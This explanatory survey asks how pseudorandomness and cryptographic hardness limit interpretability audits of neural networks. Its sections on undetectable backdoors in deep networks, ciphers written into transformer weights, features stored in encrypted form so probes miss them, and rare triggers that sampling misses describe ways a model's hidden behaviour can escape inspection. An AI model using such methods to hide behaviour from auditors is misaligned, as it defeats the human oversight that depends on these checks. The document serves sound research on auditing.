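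The watermark was harder to learn when the selection depended on the previous two tokens, and the model's limited capacity may be part of the reason. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a table for one preceding token has about a billion entries, which 7 billion parameters could hold. A table for two preceding tokens has about 33 trillion, roughly a thousand times too many. But learning the whole table isn't necessary, because the entries for common word pairs may be enough to trigger the detector. Further training on ordinary text removed the watermark.

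When a network memorises a table of PRF outputs, nobody can recover the key from its weights, provided the PRF is secure against attackers with enough compute to train the network. If a tool could recover the key, an attacker could break the PRF by collecting its outputs, training a network on them and applying the tool to the weights.

A short program and a 128-bit key would explain every entry in such a table, but no efficient tool can find that explanation in the network. The network can only repeat outputs it has stored and doesn't compute anything with the key, so an auditor who called it a lookup table would be describing its mechanism correctly.

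### Random initial weights

Every network starts with random weights, and traces of them can survive training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained transformers random text and recorded which token each one predicted next. A model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted the same token, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, for up to 10.2 percent of the inputs. With another set of random weights, a model predicted a different token most often.

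After training, the final hidden layer still showed a weak correlation with its initial state. Li and colleagues used this correlation to match trained models to their starting weights. In tests with four sets of starting weights, each trained model matched its own set, and none of the mismatched pairs they tested passed the threshold.

How much influence the starting weights keep depends on the training method. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) varied the overall scale of the starting weights in image classifiers. With stochastic gradient descent at a low learning rate, accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6 to 85 percent depending on that scale, even though every network fitted its training data almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 epochs (full passes through the data) barely reduced the gap. With the Adam optimiser the gap was only 4.3 percentage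 points, and with a well-tuned standard recipe it disappeared. This experiment measured the influence of the weights' scale, so it doesn't show whether individual random values survive.

Surviving random values could serve as a key, but anyone who reads the weights could see them. They would also be harmless unless the rest of the network used them to compute a PRF, and neither study found such a computation. A reader might still struggle to work out what a network does with its random values, since random layers can make some properties hard to find.

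### Weights set by hand

A designer can write a pseudorandom computation directly into the weights, without training. Li and Zeng proved that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can run an LCG, and that one with 17 layers can run the Mersenne Twister if it writes out intermediate steps. Their constructions are easy to read. For example, they compute the bitwise AND of an input and a constant with a weight matrix that has the constant's bits, each multiplied by the same number, on its diagonal.

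The same approach works for strong ciphers. For example, Gerault and colleagues built a ReLU version of AES, and independent reviewers for the Eurocrypt conference reproduced their results in 2026. The researchers suggest several uses for cryptography inside a network, including decrypting inputs, checking that a user is authorised and hiding a backdoor. A designer could add such a component to an otherwise normally trained network.

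Even their protected construction isn't guaranteed to hide the key from someone who reads the weights. To guarantee that, the designer would also have to obfuscate the network, which is not yet practical for a working language model.

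## Hard-to-find properties in networks with random weights

Hand-written ciphers and obfuscated circuits are contrived, but nobody designs a network with random weights to hide anything, and every ordinary network has random weights before training. Random networks are therefore a fairer test of whether typical networks have properties that no efficient tool can find.

### Learning a random two-layer network

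*Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020) shows that, for some small networks, typical weights do not share a property that makes learning easy, under an assumption about random logical formulas. Earlier hardness results allowed any weights, including ones chosen to make learning difficult. They left open whether typical weights share such a property, which would help explain why training works so well in practice.

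The networks have n inputs and one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. The output is the sum of the hidden neurons' values, clipped to between 0 and 1. About (log n)² hidden neurons are enough for the result to hold, or roughly 100 for 1,000 inputs. The hidden layer's weights are independent and random, and they can be drawn from a Gaussian distribution, from a uniform distribution over an interval, or from the two values r and −r with equal probability.

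A learner receives random inputs and the network's outputs on them, and succeeds if its predictions have a mean squared error of at most 0.1. (Always predicting 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.25.) Daniely and Vardi proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can, for every distribution of inputs, succeed with probability at least 3/4 over the draw of the weights and its own random choices.

The assumption concerns formulas made of many constraints, each requiring at least one of K variables to have a specified value. With K = 3, a constraint might require that x1 is true, x4 is false, or x7 is true. A random assignment satisfies such a constraint with probability 7/8. A random formula with 100 variables and 1,000 constraints therefore has on average 2^100 × (7/8)^1000 satisfying assignments, which is less than 2^-92. The task is to distinguish random formulas like this from satisfiable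 ones.

More constraints make the task easier. The best algorithms that Daniely and Vardi cite need about n^1.5 constraints when K = 3, and about n^(K/2) for larger K, with K/2 rounded up. Daniely and Vardi assume that no fixed power of n gives enough constraints for every K. As with pseudorandom functions, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't contradict this assumption.

It follows that no property shared by most of these networks makes them easy to learn. Suppose that 90 percent of random networks had some property, and that an algorithm learned any network with the property 90 percent of the time. The algorithm would then learn a random network at least 81 percent of the time, which the theorem rules out. Daniely and Vardi call such a property "natural", but it is a property of weights, unrelated to Razborov and Rudich's tests on truth tables.

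The theorem covers every learning algorithm, whereas earlier results on random networks covered only restricted ones, such as statistical query learners. But the learner in the theorem can't choose its inputs and never sees the weights, and an auditor usually has much better access. An auditor with the weights doesn't need to learn the function, because the weights determine every output. The theorem's input distribution may also depend on the weights, so the theorem doesn't show that random networks are hard to learn on ordinary images or Gaussian noise.

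### Colliding inputs in Gaussian layers

Some properties of a random network are hard to find even when all the weights are known. A layer with n inputs, m < n outputs, and independent Gaussian weights compresses its input. Such layers are useful because they roughly preserve distances. Johnson and Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that, after rescaling, such a random map nearly preserves the distances within any set of points chosen before the weights are drawn, provided the number of points is at most exponential in m.

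The layer can't preserve every distance, because there are too many possible inputs. Suppose it has 1,000 input bits and 100 outputs. The difference between two inputs is a vector of 1,000 entries, each −1, 0 or 1, and there are 3^1000 (about 10^477) such vectors. The layer shrinks any given non-zero vector by a factor of 1,000 or more with probability about 3 × 10^-280, so on average about 4 × 10^197 of them shrink that much. Each corresponds to at least one collision, a pair of inputs with unusually close outputs. The two inputs usually differ in about two thirds of their bits, so they are not close to begin with.

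Ignoring constant factors, the largest shrinkage that exists is about 3^(n/m), or about 59,000 in this example. If the entries can be any whole numbers from −B to B, it is about (2B + 1)^(n/m).

Such vectors seem hard to find. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) gives efficient algorithms for finding vectors that the layer shrinks by a factor of about B√(n/m), ignoring logarithmic factors. This factor is only about 3 in the example. The paper also gives evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better, even with access to every weight in the layer.

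A single output with six weights shows why the search is difficult. Suppose the weights are 0.31, 1.12, 0.47, 0.85, 1.63 and 0.28, and the aim is to give each a plus or minus sign so that the total is close to zero. A simple method takes the weights in order and always picks the sign that keeps the running total smallest. It ends with a total of −0.84. The best choice is

(0.47 + 1.63 + 0.28) − (0.31 + 1.12 + 0.85) = 0.10.

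Anyone can try all the combinations with six weights, but there are far too many to try when there are 1,000 weights and 100 totals to keep small at once.

The difficulty depends on the inputs being bounded whole numbers. If the entries could be any real numbers, one could quickly use linear algebra to find a non-zero vector that the layer maps to zero. Rounding that vector to whole numbers introduces errors, so the layer no longer maps it to zero. Scaling the vector up before rounding would make these errors relatively small, but the bound on the entries limits how much it can be scaled.

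Two results suggest that the search is hard. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues proved that a broad family of algorithms that fix each entry in turn, as the method above does, can't shrink vectors much more than their own algorithm does. They also showed by reduction that any polynomial-time algorithm that shrank vectors by much more than a factor of B√n, or about 32 in the example, would also solve the hardest cases of standard lattice problems, which most cryptographers believe is infeasible. These problems concern general lattices, whereas Anthropic's quantum algorithm applies only to structured ones. For factors between about 3 and 32, the evidence covers only the restricted family.

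### Collisions in deep networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended this result to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must compress its input and keep its random Gaussian weights during training. The inputs must be bounded whole numbers, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. The later layers must not stretch or shrink distances by more than a limited factor, but a developer can train them in any way within that limit.

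Suppose the limit is a factor of 4. If two inputs are within distance d of each other after the first layer, their final outputs are at most 4d apart. Conversely, if their final outputs are within d, they were at most 4d apart after the first layer. An efficient method for finding collisions in the whole network would therefore find them in the first layer too. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small positive number, is compatible with this condition, but plain ReLU is not because it maps all negative values to zero.

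This result limits what tools that read weights can find, even if the network isn't obfuscated and its designer is honest. An auditor can show by counting that collisions (very different inputs with nearly the same output) exist, but can't produce one. A tool's failure to find collisions in this network would therefore be no evidence that there were none. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa also show that whoever trains such a network can exploit this hardness to gain an ability that no efficient user of the finished weights has.

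Collisions barely affect how the network behaves on ordinary inputs. In the 1,000-bit example, two randomly chosen inputs have about a 3 × 10^-280 chance of forming a thousandfold collision. But collisions matter to someone who needs a guarantee about all inputs or expects an attacker. The proof doesn't cover most networks in use, because developers normally train the first layer along with the rest.

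### The no-coincidence conjecture

Anyone who has a colliding pair can prove that it collides by running the network on both inputs. This evidence is short and easy to check, even though nobody can find it efficiently. A network might also have a surprising property for which no short evidence exists. In that case, even a search with unlimited time would not produce an explanation that an auditor could check.

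The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that this doesn't happen in mathematics. According to his no-coincidence principle, if an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs, there is a reason for it. If 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) looks for ways to explain the behaviour of neural networks by analysing their weights. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), a paper from ARC, turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

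The conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate maps different inputs to different outputs. A circuit C takes and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For a random circuit, this would be an extraordinary coincidence. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs behave like random strings, each one ends in n zeros with probability 2^-n, so on average 2^n of them do. The chance that none does is about

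(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ exp(−2^n).

With n = 20, the circuit has 60 input bits, and about 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. On average, 1,048,576 of them give outputs that also end in 20 zeros. The chance that none does is about one in 10^455,391.

ARC suggests a distribution of random circuits with n² layers of n gates, where each gate acts on three bits. For n = 20 that is 8,000 gates, and there are at most about 10^69,612 such circuits. This is so much smaller than 10^455,391 that we would not expect even one of them to have the property by chance. Yet some do, such as a circuit that flips every bit, which turns an input ending in 20 zeros into an output ending in 20 ones. The heuristic count fails for this circuit because the circuit has an obvious structure, and the conjecture is that every such exception has a checkable structure behind it.

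### The verifier and the 99 percent condition

The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π and meets two conditions:

- If C has property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
- For 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

For the circuit that flips every bit, the advice could be a trace of the last input bit through the circuit, showing that the last output bit is always its opposite. A verifier can check this quickly, and such a trace would almost never exist for a random circuit with hundreds of layers. But a single verifier must work for every circuit with property P, whatever structure gives the circuit that property.

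The advice doesn't have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n bits thoroughly. Whether an output ends in n zeros then depends only on the middle n bits of the input, so there are 2^n cases instead of 2^(2n). The chance that none of them gives an output ending in n zeros is about 1/e, or 37 percent. The verifier has to accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, and it may also accept the rest, because such circuits are a tiny share of random ones. The advice only needs to be the fact that the first n bits are unchanged.

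The conjecture would be much less plausible if it didn't allow the verifier to make mistakes. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is as hard as deciding whether a circuit D ever outputs 1. To see this, build a reversible circuit that runs D on the first n bits of its input, then leaves the input unchanged if D outputs 1 and flips the last n bits if D outputs 0. This circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. If a verifier made no mistakes, every circuit that never outputs 1 would therefore have a short, checkable proof of that fact. That is equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

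ARC chose reversible circuits after simpler versions failed. One version required evidence that a circuit with a single output bit always returns 1. A verifier could check this without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Sufficiently deep ordinary random circuits also often compute constant functions, so it isn't surprising when one always returns 1. Random reversible circuits avoid this problem, and researchers conjecture that they are pseudorandom permutations when deep enough. Sampling doesn't help with property P, since a typical circuit violates it on only one in 2^n of the relevant inputs. At n = 100, finding a violation would take about 10^30 trials.

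### What the conjecture would mean for interpretability

ARC's interest comes from trained networks. A network such as GPT-4 predicts its training data far better than a network with random weights would. This would also be an outrageous coincidence unless something in the weights explained it. ARC wants such explanations so that it can detect when a network produces an output for an unusual reason, or estimate how often a rare failure will occur. It does not expect people to be able to understand them.

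If the conjecture is true, every reversible circuit with property P has some feature that almost all random circuits lack and that an efficient algorithm can check, given the right advice. Dunbar and Aaronson think this would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. But the conjecture implies only that good advice exists. Finding it could still be as hard as finding a cipher's key or a collision in a Gaussian layer. ARC also acknowledges that the advice might not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense.

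If the conjecture is false, every efficient verifier either misses some circuits with property P or accepts too many random ones. ARC writes that a refutation might make it lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable in its sense. Dunbar and Aaronson go further and suggest that inscrutable circuits could then be common and that we should expect AI models to contain them. A refutation alone would not show this, because it could rest on one strange circuit for each verifier, and training might never produce anything similar.

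Deliberately obfuscating a circuit doesn't necessarily produce a counterexample. If someone takes a circuit with an obvious structure and obfuscates it with a known method, the advice can include the original circuit and the obfuscator's random choices. The verifier can then repeat the obfuscation and check that it gives the same result. This advice exists even though an auditor who has only the obfuscated circuit may have no way to find it.

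ARC's researchers also examined small reversible circuits with property P and found obvious structure that explained the property. This supports the conjecture only weakly, since small circuits have little room for complicated structure.

### When random networks behave like random functions

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson asked which random networks could replace them. The counting argument only works if different inputs give nearly independent outputs. Dunbar and Aaronson found that, with suitably scaled Gaussian weights, this happens in wide, deep networks exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and averages to zero over standard Gaussian inputs.

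The condition comes from following the correlation between two inputs through the layers. In a very wide network, if a neuron's values on the two inputs have correlation k at one layer, their correlation at the next is

average of σ(z1)·σ(z2) / average of σ(z)²,

where z1 and z2 are standard Gaussian variables with correlation k. When k = 0, the top of this fraction is the square of σ's average. Uncorrelated values therefore stay uncorrelated only if that average is zero.

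The activation tanh meets the condition because it is symmetric about zero. Plain ReLU doesn't, since it is never negative and has an average of 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Even two completely uncorrelated values have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, one layer later. Subtracting 0.4 from ReLU's output is enough to reverse the trend:

| Layers passed | Correlation with plain ReLU | Correlation with shifted ReLU |
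|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

With plain ReLU, the correlation approaches 1, so a deep random network gives nearly the same output for every input, up to scale. With shifted ReLU or tanh, the correlation approaches 0. These results agree with earlier findings that random ReLU networks favour simple functions and random tanh networks favour complex ones.

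These figures are for networks of infinite width. A network of width n has additional effects of order 1/n. For shifted ReLU, the correlation eventually falls by about 27 percent per layer, to roughly 10^-4 after 30 layers and 10^-13 after 100. For the effects of finite width to be as small, each layer would need very roughly 10,000 neurons in the 30-layer network and more than ten trillion in the 100-layer one. The required width grows exponentially with depth. Dunbar and Aaronson's proof also relies on an approximation from physics-style calculations, which assumes that even smaller effects of finite width remain small.

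William Gay and co-authors proved in 2025 that the outputs of polynomial-size random reversible circuits have exponentially small dependence, whereas the dependence in networks of polynomial width may be only polynomially small.

### The conjecture for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson nevertheless propose a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with n inputs, n outputs, width n and depth proportional to log n. Each input is +1 or −1, and the property is that no setting of the inputs makes all n outputs negative. As before, a polynomial-time verifier must accept every network with the property, given suitable advice, and must reject all advice for 99 percent of random networks. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether this version is true.

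As written, however, this property isn't rare. There are 2^n inputs, and each gives an all-negative output with probability 2^-n, so a random network has one such input on average. If the outputs were independent, about 1/e of random networks, or 37 percent, would have no such input. No verifier could accept all of these networks and also reject 99 percent of random ones.

A stricter property would repair the conjecture, for example that the first n/2 output values are never all negative. A random network would violate this property on 2^(n/2) inputs on average, which is about 10^15 for n = 100, and the chance of no violation would be about exp(−2^(n/2)).

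Even a repaired version would apply only to untrained networks. Training changes the weights in ways that depend on the data, and nobody has a similar count for trained networks.

### Raising the 99 percent

The 99 percent figure is somewhat arbitrary. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, 2025) showed how to raise it under an extra assumption, by using a verifier to check its own mistakes. A false positive is a circuit that lacks property P but that some advice makes the verifier accept.

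1. A false positive has a short proof that it is one, consisting of an input that violates P and the advice that the verifier accepts. Recognising false positives is therefore a problem in NP.
2. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is NP-complete. An efficient procedure f can therefore turn any circuit C into another circuit f(C) that lacks P exactly when C is a false positive.
3. The new verifier asks for advice on both C and f(C), and accepts only if the old verifier accepts both.

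If C has property P, f(C) has it too, and good advice exists for both. If C is a false positive, f(C) also lacks the property. The old verifier may reject f(C), in which case the new verifier avoids wrongly accepting C.

De Bona assumes that in each round this removes at least a fixed share δ of the remaining false positives. After m rounds, at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)^m of the circuits without property P are still false positives. If δ is one half, 14 rounds reduce the share from one in a hundred to less than one in a million.

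If f takes time proportional to the square of the circuit's size, each round doubles the exponent in the bound on the verifier's running time, so after 14 rounds the exponent is 16,384 times as large. The verifier still runs in polynomial time for any fixed error rate, but no computer could run it.

The assumption could fail, because the procedure f might turn every false positive into a circuit with the same misleading structure. Repeating the check would then remove no false positives. De Bona considers the assumption quite reasonable, but an ARC researcher replied that they did not see why it should hold.

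In another reply, ARC explains why amplification is unlikely to be possible with only a small increase in running time. For n = 20 there are at most about 10^69,612 circuits, so an error rate below one in 10^69,613 would mean the verifier makes no mistakes. If its running time grew only in proportion to the number of digits in 10^69,613, the result would be a perfect polynomial-time verifier, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

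### The state of the conjecture in December 2026

De Bona leans towards thinking the conjecture is false, but points out that it would be very hard to refute. If NP equalled coNP, a perfect verifier would exist and the conjecture would be true, so a refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. Proving the conjecture may also be impossible. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by chance. Someone might still find a verifier that appears to work without being able to prove that it does.

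No proof or refutation of the no-coincidence conjecture appears to have been published by early December 2026. ARC's research has moved on to a related idea, that analysing a network's weights can estimate its average behaviour at least as well as sampling can. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes this idea as central to ARC's agenda. On 4 December, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a stronger form of the idea, but this leaves the no-coincidence conjecture open.

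## Which interpretability claims survive

Pseudorandomness can rule out some claims about a network without affecting others. For example, an auditor who can't find colliding inputs in a network with a random Gaussian first layer can still measure its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The table covers five common claims, assuming that secure pseudorandom functions (PRFs) and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist.

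| Claim | Access needed | Does pseudorandomness defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| This mechanism produces this behaviour. | Weights, and the ability to alter activations | No. An experiment can test it on the inputs in question. |
| This known feature is present. | Activations and labelled examples | No, if a probe finds the feature. Failing to find it proves little, because a network can store a feature in encrypted form. |
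| The average behaviour on a stated input distribution is such. | Inputs and outputs | No, within sampling error. Doing better than sampling takes the weights, and nobody has a general method for trained networks. |
| This score separates structured networks from unstructured ones. | Inputs and outputs, or weights | Yes, if the score uses only inputs and outputs and has to work for every small network. Obfuscation also limits scores that use weights. |
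| Nothing harmful is hidden anywhere. | Weights, and a guarantee for every input | Yes, if someone may have built the network to pass inspection. For ordinary training, the question is open. |

### One mechanism and one behaviour

Researchers test a claim about a mechanism by altering the mechanism. When Tao and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head, their transformer often behaved as if its number sequence had a smaller modulus. This is evidence about what that head does, and it would be equally strong if another part of the network computed a cipher.

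Such evidence covers only the inputs that the researcher tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended it to continuous regions of inputs. They ran a copy of the proposed circuit beside the full network, gave both the same input, and used verification software to prove that their outputs differed by at most a set amount everywhere in the region. On standard vision models, this method produced circuits with that guarantee, while circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after a tiny change to the input.

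Even a proven circuit need not be the only one. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network with two input bits and six components, whose values are

x2, x1, x1, x1 ⊕ x2, x1 ⊕ x2 and 0.

The network takes the exclusive or of all six components, so its output is x2. The first component alone gives the same output, but so do the second and fourth together. A researcher who finds either circuit has found a mechanism sufficient for the behaviour, but can't conclude that it is the only one.

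Testing components one at a time can also mislead. The first three components together give x2, and removing any one of them changes the answer. But removing the second and third together leaves the answer unchanged, so the pair is unnecessary.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find circuits in fully connected networks. They call a circuit, or set of neurons, sufficient if it still gives the network's output without the other neurons. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete, even when the circuit only has to match the network's output on a single input.

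If the circuit has to work for every input, the problem is complete for a class that most theorists believe is harder than NP, because even checking a proposed circuit means confirming that it agrees with the network on every input. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Adolfi and colleagues also considered five kinds of approximate solution and found that none made the hard versions easy.

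They did find a weaker goal that is easy to reach. A quasi-minimal circuit gives the right output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without, though many of its other neurons may be useless. Suppose a network gives the right output with all of its million neurons and the wrong output with none. If neurons are added one at a time in a fixed order, some addition must turn a wrong output into the right one. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests, whereas testing every set of 20 neurons would take about 4 × 10^101 tests.

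This may explain the mixed results of a popular method that removes components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues point out that the method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problem of finding a smallest circuit. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which can look convincing on the tested inputs but fail on others.

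### Worst-case and cryptographic hardness

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem fails on some instances, but those instances might be rare. An efficient method that found the smallest circuit in all but one network in a billion would be consistent with the NP-hardness result.

Cryptography requires that someone can draw a key at random and be nearly certain that no efficient algorithm can recover it. An attack that worked for even one percent of keys would break the cipher. A PRF therefore gives a stronger barrier than NP-hardness, because the interpretability tool fails on the functions given by nearly all keys.

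SAT solvers are programs that search for an assignment that satisfies a logical formula. This problem is NP-complete, yet they often succeed on very large formulas from industry. They fail on formulas that encode the search for a full AES key. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using SAT solvers for the single-input circuit problem, because it can be translated efficiently into a formula. The version that covers every input cannot be translated efficiently in this way unless a standard conjecture is false.

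One of the approximation results rules out efficient algorithms that are wrong in only a small number of cases. But the number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, so the hard cases could be a vanishing share of the total. The proofs also build hard networks by translating other problems into weights, and training may never produce anything similar. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

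### Features that a probe finds or misses

Suppose a probe for past tense correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 new sentences, half of which are in the past tense. Guessing would get about 500 right, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the activations clearly carry information about tense. A pseudorandom computation elsewhere in the network can't invalidate this result. But the network may not use this information, and testing whether it does requires another experiment.

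A probe's failure to find a feature is much weaker evidence. A designer could make a network store a feature bit b as b ⊕ F_s(x), where x is the input and F_s is a PRF whose key is in a later layer. That layer computes F_s(x) and uses it to recover b. Unless b can be efficiently computed from the other activations, a probe trained on labelled examples would have to learn the PRF to read b, which no efficient method can do. Someone who read the later layer's weights might still find the key.

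Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work. He recommends using them alongside other methods, so that no single method has to catch everything.

### Averages from samples and from weights

An auditor can estimate a network's average behavior without understanding how the network works. If a chatbot answers 1 percent of some population of questions wrongly, testing it on a million questions drawn at random from that population will give an estimate that is typically off by about 0.01 percentage points. This is true of every network, even one built around a cipher, because it depends only on the random choice of questions. The estimate may be wrong for users who ask different kinds of questions.

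Rare behaviour takes many more samples to estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once. Suppose the conditions are independent and each holds for one input in a million. The detector then reports a catastrophe with probability 10^-18, and estimating this directly would take about 10^18 samples. An auditor who knows how the detector works can estimate the three probabilities separately with about three million samples and multiply them.

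ARC conjectures that, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, this kind of analysis can always do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The analysis must be "mechanistic", which has no formal definition but roughly means that it can't rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones.

For example, suppose a function of 20 bits returns 1 on all hundred inputs tested, while a simple analysis of its structure predicts an average of 0. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator includes only the hundred known cases, giving 100/2^20, or about 0.0001, until there is an explanation of why the function should return 1 on other inputs.

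### ARC's results for random networks

ARC has a method for estimating the average output of wide networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling. The method, described in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), calculates how each layer changes the distribution of its inputs. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron has weights 3 and 4, and its inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables. Its weighted sum is then Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5, so we can calculate its average output, 5/√(2π) or about 2, without running the network.

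In later layers the sums are only approximately Gaussian, so the method also tracks cumulants, which describe how the values of one or more neurons vary together. The first two orders are means and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. Tracking more orders takes more computation but gives a smaller error if the network is wide enough.

Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of fixed depth and small enough errors, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU networks. At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling.

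The method also did well on rare events, estimating probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30 percent. It used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, which would have only about a 1 percent chance of including even one such event.

Trained networks are harder to analyze than random ones. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, so the method would need advice about which ones to track. An OpenAI model disproved the stronger form of ARC's principle, but the proven results for random networks do not depend on that form.

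Pseudorandomness can make an average easier to estimate. A secure pseudorandom function returns 1 on almost exactly half its inputs, because otherwise sampling would distinguish it from a random function. An estimator that treats unexplained outputs as coin flips therefore gets the average right. An obfuscated network that always returns 1 is harder for a mechanistic estimator. Sampling would reveal the pattern immediately, but the explanation that a mechanistic estimator needs may be infeasible to find.

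### Proofs about a small transformer

In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and co-authors used interpretability to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of trained transformers. Their one-layer models take a short list of numbers and return the largest. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by running the model on all of them.

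Understanding the mechanism allows a shorter proof. The attention head gives most of its weight to the largest number and copies that number to the output. The proof then only needs to show that the smaller numbers never get enough weight to change the answer, which a computer can check for large groups of inputs at once.

Gross, Agrawal and their co-authors tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random seeds. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound. The main obstacle was the small, apparently structureless error left over at each step. A short proof has to assume the worst case for each error, and these add up even if they could never occur together.

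These proofs give certainty about an average over every input, which sampling can't provide. But they cover a tiny model and a task with a known correct answer. Running a language model on every sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take about 10^47 runs, so a proof about such a model would have to rely heavily on shortcuts. If the model contained a PRF, a proof could treat the PRF's output as unknown, but the bound would be useful only if that output had little effect on the answer.

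### Interpretability scores for random transformers

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of dictionary entries, so researchers often score them automatically. A language model describes what the passages that activate an entry have in common. The score measures how well a language model can use this description to tell which highlighted words activate the entry.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automated interpretability scores fall when the transformer has random weights. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control where every word received a new random vector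 each time it appeared.

A random transformer probably scores well because it still represents each word consistently. A dictionary entry that responds only to the word "whale" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about whales.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models with another measure, the entropy of each entry's activity across tokens. An entry that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if the entries there represented more abstract features, whereas most entries in the random models continued to respond to only one or a few tokens.

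The evidence on the scores is mixed. Heap and colleagues cite work by Trenton Bricken and co-authors in which the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. In their own tests, Heap and colleagues found a wider gap for smaller models. They also cite Adam Karvonen and co-authors, who found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found learned features, not that autoencoders fail to find them.

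In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each dictionary entry had to stay close to its random starting direction. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of targeted edits to the model, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

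Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some of them much more common than others. Each of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent.

None of these failures is due to pseudorandomness. A random transformer predicts text very badly, so it is easy to distinguish from a trained one, and a better score could separate them. The natural proofs theorem rules out a more ambitious score that could serve as a universal structure detector on truth tables. Obfuscation limits scores that read weights, because it can make a tidy network and a tangled one score almost the same if they have the same size and compute the same function.

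### A trigger that sampling misses

Suppose a network behaves harmfully on one input in 2^40, which is about 1.1 trillion. In a billion random samples, the expected number of harmful outputs is

10^9 / 2^40 ≈ 0.0009,

or about 0.001. The auditor therefore has less than a one in a thousand chance of seeing the behaviour even once. It would take about 3.3 trillion samples to have a 95 percent chance.

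If an auditor finds no harmful behaviour in a billion samples, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the harmful share is below about three in a billion. This claim about average behaviour is legitimate, but the upper bound is about 3,300 times the true rate. The low rate also doesn't protect against someone who knows the trigger, because they can use it on their first attempt.

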